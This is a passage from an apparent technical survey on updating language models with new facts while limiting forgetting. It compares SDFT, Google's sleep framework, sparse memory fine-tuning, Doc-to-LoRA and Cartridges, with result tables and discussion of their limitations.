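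In theory, SDFT should minimise the KL divergence from student to teacher, which weights each token by the student's probability. That weight is tiny for a name the student never produces. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues found that the opposite direction, which weights tokens by the teacher's probability, worked best in practice.

The experiment on new facts tested Qwen2.5-7B on questions written from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025. The articles total about 200,000 tokens. Indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, are those that don't mention the article's subject. All results are percentages.

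| Method | All details correct | Correct, possibly incomplete | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training on the articles | 9 | 37 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| SDFT | 89 | 100 | 98 |
| RAG, always given the right article | 91 | 100 | 100 |

SDFT came within two points of RAG on every measure, and RAG with a real retriever might score lower than SDFT. The result is strong evidence that a model can draw inferences from facts stored in its weights when the training is good enough.

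The evidence on forgetting comes from other experiments, in which the model learned skills instead of facts: answering chemistry questions, using software tools and reasoning about medical cases. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues used six general tests to check whether the model kept its old abilities. SDFT improved each new skill without a significant loss on these tests, while ordinary fine-tuning caused substantial losses. When one model learned all three skills in turn, it kept the earlier ones with SDFT but not with ordinary fine-tuning. Three updates are far fewer than the thousands in editing benchmarks.

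*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) proposes a theory of why self-distillation preserves earlier skills better than ordinary fine-tuning. It treats reasoning as a path through a network of possible steps. A hint in the teacher's prompt changes the teacher's probabilities only at the step where the student went wrong, so training leaves most other steps alone. Ordinary fine-tuning trains every step of the supplied solution, including steps the model could already do in its own way. In the paper's experiment, a model learned algebra and then probability, and its algebra survived self-distillation but was damaged by fine-tuning.

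SDFT needs about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and takes about four times as long. It also needs a model that uses its prompt well. On the chemistry questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with SDFT than with fine-tuning, but a 7-billion-parameter model scored four points higher with SDFT, and a 14-billion-parameter model scored seven points higher. If the trend continues, SDFT should suit current large models better than the ones in these tests.

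The student can also pick up phrases that make sense only for the teacher. Some trained models began answers with "Based on the text" when they had been given no text. Ignoring the first few tokens during training mostly fixed this.

### Google's sleep framework

*The sleep framework*, a Google Research blog post from 27 October 2026, presents a way for a model to keep learning facts after release while limiting forgetting. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes the details. The name "sleep" comes from an analogy with human memory. The model takes in new text while "awake" and trains on text it generates itself while "asleep".

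The model contains a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different rates. A fast block might change its weights every 1,000 steps and the next block every 10,000. Each update to the fast block can overwrite something it learned recently, so the first phase of sleep, memory consolidation, moves that knowledge to the slower block beforehand:

1. The system calculates the fast block's next update but doesn't apply it yet.
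2. It adds a small low-rank module, called an expert, to the slower block. The teacher is the model as it stands, and the student is the model with the fast block's new weights and the new expert.
3. It trains only the new expert until the student behaves like the teacher.
4. It applies the fast block's update and clears the experts which that block had collected during earlier sleeps.

In this example, the slower block receives ten transfers before its own update. The training loss combines distillation with a reward for continuing the teacher's text as the teacher does, judged by both meaning and wording.

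In the second phase, called dreaming, the model writes practice texts about the new information. During writing, the system switches on a randomly chosen extra expert in each block to mix in unrelated knowledge. It then selects the texts that seem most useful, plus a few random ones, and fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each. The model is rewarded for texts that improved a copy's test score.

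Behrouz and colleagues tested whether a model had learned new facts from passages in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, by asking it the questions without showing it the passages. SEAL, an earlier method, also trains a model to write useful study material. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly after the model learned one passage or 200.

| Method | 1 passage | 200 passages |
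|---|---|---|
| No update | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| Sleep | 48.9 | 46.2 |

Most of the gain came from dreaming, the part that resembles SEAL, and the full method scored only two to three points higher than SEAL. A model trained with the full method still got more than half of the questions wrong. The experiment used all 200 passages in a single training run, so it doesn't test successive updates. It also didn't compare the method with RAG or check whether the model kept its old abilities.

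The main test of forgetting taught the model to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages missing from its original training. With three consolidation stages, it did almost as well on both as when it had learned each alone. A model that relied only on its prompt lost most of its gains. Ordinary fine-tuning caused severe forgetting of at least one of the languages. These results are encouraging, but they cover only two updates, both of which taught skills rather than facts.

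The sleep model was compared with RAG only in a test of finding facts in very long texts. Llama 8B with RAG became less accurate as the texts got longer, while the sleep model stayed accurate up to 10 million tokens. However, the sleep model was trained for that test and did much worse without the training.

Behrouz and colleagues attribute forgetting to a lack of capacity and add experts to increase it. Kaplan and colleagues' experiments with invented names suggest that overlap between facts matters more than capacity. Behrouz and colleagues tested the added experts on mathematics problems, where removing them lowered scores by only about one point. This test didn't measure how much the added experts reduce forgetting.

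The framework also shifts some of the burden to training, storage and routing. Each sleep uses training time and takes up another expert, although clearing old experts frees some space. A router has to choose the right experts for each input, a scope decision much like the one in WISE. In the suggested implementation, the developer reserves all the extra parameters at the start and so has to estimate in advance how much the model will need to learn.

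### Sparse memory fine-tuning

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) reduced interference by choosing which weights to train. They replaced one feed-forward layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, both trained weights. For each token, the layer performs four separate lookups, each of which finds the 32 slots whose keys best match the current input. The layer then combines the values of those slots.

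Training every slot that a new fact activates still causes forgetting, because some of those slots also help with grammar or other general tasks. The method therefore scores slots with TF-IDF, a formula from document search that favours words common in one document but rare in others. For slot $i$, the score is

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \times \ln\frac{|B| + 1}{b(i) + 1}$$

Here $c(i)$ counts how often the new text uses the slot, $|B|$ is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text (1,000), and $b(i)$ is how many of those batches use the slot. If all of them use a slot, the logarithm is zero and the slot won't change, however often the new text uses it. If only nine use it, the logarithm is about 4.6.

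For single facts, training changed the 500 slots with the highest scores. Each slot's value contains 1,024 numbers, so an update altered about half a million of the model's weights. In a sample of facts, the question and all the training paraphrases usually shared between 100 and 500 slots, and sometimes 25 shared slots were enough for a correct answer.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, with one training step on paraphrases of each. They then measured its score on Natural Questions, the search queries also used to test WISE. The score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning. The model learned at least as many of the new facts with the sparse method as with the other two. In a second experiment, they trained the model on 1,824 Wikipedia paragraphs, one at a time. All three methods could reach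 the same accuracy on questions about the paragraphs, but the sparse method again caused much less forgetting.

This is the best evidence in this group that a model can store a long series of facts in its weights with little general damage. But the model was small and knew little to begin with. The version without a memory layer seems to have scored only about 0.14 out of 1 on Natural Questions at the start. The tests of old knowledge were also general rather than focused on questions close to the new facts, which probably use many of the same slots as those facts.

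Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues report no score for RAG, which they consider the natural solution for facts today. They are more interested in skills such as coding, where it is less clear what a system should retrieve.

The original method requires a model with a memory layer from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) removes this requirement by adding memory layers to already trained models. The adapted models learned quickly and forgot little, while fully fine-tuned models learned less and became much worse at mathematical reasoning. An alternative way of scoring the slots, based on KL divergence, preserved old abilities better when the training signal was weak. The trade-off between learning and retention became milder but remained, since the best balance still depended on the task.

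### Turning a document into an adapter or a cache

Context distillation is slow if a developer has to repeat it for every new document. Charakorn and colleagues trained a second network to do it in one step. Their system, Doc-to-LoRA, reads a document and outputs a LoRA module that makes the model answer as if the document were in its prompt. The second network has 309 million weights, and they trained it on about 3.2 million texts with questions about them.

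The main experiments used the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. On SQuAD, the model with the generated module scored about 82% as high as it did with the passage in the prompt, and absorbing each passage took less than a second. Ordinary context distillation with 100 generated questions reached 65% on a smaller sample and took more than ten minutes per passage. Longer documents were harder for Doc-to-LoRA, which kept about 86% of the prompted score on a multi-hop test but only around half on two other tests.

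The module also interfered with answering unrelated questions. Charakorn and colleagues generated a module from the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and then asked SQuAD questions without their passages. The score fell from 0.201 to 0.096, even though the sentence contained no facts that could conflict with the answers. Ordinary context distillation didn't cause this drop. The researchers suspect that the second network learned to treat every question as being about the document, because its training included only such questions.

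A system could avoid the damage by loading the module only for questions about the document, but it would then need a module retriever that makes the same scope decision as a text retriever. Two similar methods, *SHINE* (2026) and *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), change how the second network reads the document and produces the module, but still generate a separate module for each text.

In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) compress the document into a cache instead. When a model reads a prompt, it computes keys and values for every token and keeps them in memory so it doesn't have to read the text again. For a 128,000-token prompt, this cache takes up 84 gigabytes in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A cartridge is a much smaller cache whose keys and values are learned through training, while the model's weights stay fixed.

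A cartridge trained to predict the document's text memorised the document perfectly, but the model then handled other kinds of questions badly. Eyuboglu and colleagues instead had the model write conversations about the document and trained the cartridge on them with context distillation. On long documents, this matched the quality of putting the full text in the prompt and used 38.6 times less memory. At that ratio, the 84 gigabytes would shrink to about 2.2.

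Removing a cartridge restores the original model exactly, and a system can load several together without retraining them. Keeping them separate seems important. When Behrouz and colleagues used cartridges as a baseline for learning two languages in sequence, the model severely forgot at least one of the languages. A library of separate cartridges avoids that problem, but it is again an external store, holding compressed documents instead of text. Someone still has to choose which cartridges to load, and correcting one sentence in a document may require retraining its cartridge.

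### Successive updates and replaced facts

All of these experiments are much smaller than WikiBigEdit. The longest sequence, with sparse memory fine-tuning, had fewer than 2,000 updates, and Doc-to-LoRA started from the original model for each document. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) concludes that existing remedies for forgetting still involve a trade-off between learning and retention or require extra data, computation or model components.

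These experiments also do not replace a fact the model has only recently learned. If Burnham left office, a developer could give the teacher a page about his successor and train again. But if the teacher's store still contained the page about Burnham, the teacher might name Burnham, and the new training would reinforce the outdated answer.
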